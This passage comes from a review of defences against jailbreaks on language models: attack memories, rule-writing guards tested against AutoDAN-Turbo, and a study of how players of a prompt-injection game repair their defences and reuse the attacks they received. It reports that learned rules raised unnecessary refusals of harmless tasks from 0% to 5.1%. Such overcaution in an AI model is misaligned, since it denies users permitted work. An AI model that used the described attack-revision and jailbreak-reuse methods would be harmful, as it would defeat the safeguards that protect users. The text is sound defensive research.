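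The memory mattered more in a second mode, in which the defence model writes a warning to place before the user's prompt. Adding attacks to the memory reduced the new attack method's success rate from 14.8% to 4.3% on the smallest language model, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% on the largest. Attack methods already covered in training succeeded very slightly more often on two of the three models. Unlike a signature database, a memory that supplies only two entries at a time may get worse at stopping old attacks as it grows, because a new entry can displace a more useful old one.

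Adding to the memory takes almost no compute, but the original training ran on 16 H100 processors for an unstated time. The guard wrongly blocked none of the school mathematics problems in one test and 0.53% of the general-knowledge questions in another. Neither test resembles the mix of requests a public service receives.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) stores written rules rather than relying on attack prompts alone. After each task, a language model judges the full record of the agent's actions. If the result was harmful, the system writes a rule describing when the danger arises, what to check and how to respond. It adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions for later tasks.

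They measured the value of each step with AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that revises its prompts after seeing the model's answers:

| Defence | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, never updated | 97.9 |
| Memory of past attacks | 42.3 |
| Rules written from those attacks | 28.1 |
| Related rules merged under general ones | 17.8 |

Using general rules improves on storing attacks much as signatures for whole malware families improve on file hashes. It has a similar weakness, because an attack has to succeed before the system can write a rule about it. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules may not help against attacks very different from earlier ones.

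In one test, rules learned from attacks lowered an agent's score on harmless tasks from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised unnecessary refusals from 0% to 5.1%. The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the system kept learning during the harmless tasks, because the judge misclassified some of them as attacks and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. An operator who lets such a system update itself therefore needs to watch for false alarms that lead to more false alarms.

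### What people do after a breach

The ability to update a defence quickly helps only if someone uses it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how people respond to attacks in *What Victims Take Away*, using records from an online game played in 2023 and 2024. Each player wrote instructions for a language model that guarded an account, and tried to persuade other players' models to grant access. After an attack, the defender could read its full text.

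In 73% of 12,531 breaches, the account's owner did not return within a week. Among owners who did return, 32% had changed their defence within an hour of the breach, 62% within a day and 78% within a week. How long an attack went unanswered (D in the earlier cost model) therefore depended mostly on whether the owner returned. A company with staff on duty should respond faster than these players did.

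The repairs partly worked. After a repair, the success rate of closely related attacks against that defender fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders over the same period. The 95% interval is wide, from 13.3 to 36.2 points, because only 203 breaches had enough later attacks for the comparison. The drop was 47.4 points for the exact text that had caused the breach, so these handwritten repairs, like text patterns, protected best against repeats of the same wording.

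The records also helped attackers. When an attack beat a defender, the defender used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks the defender had not received. In 23.2% of the successful attacks where the model granted access directly, the attacker used a text they had first received as a victim.

Sharing a database of jailbreaks also shares the attacks, because the text of a jailbreak, unlike a file hash, is a working copy of the attack. Chen and colleagues suggest describing the technique to defenders without the full text, but they have not tested whether defenders could still make good repairs. A provider that updates a guard centrally can avoid the problem, because its customers never need to see the attack.
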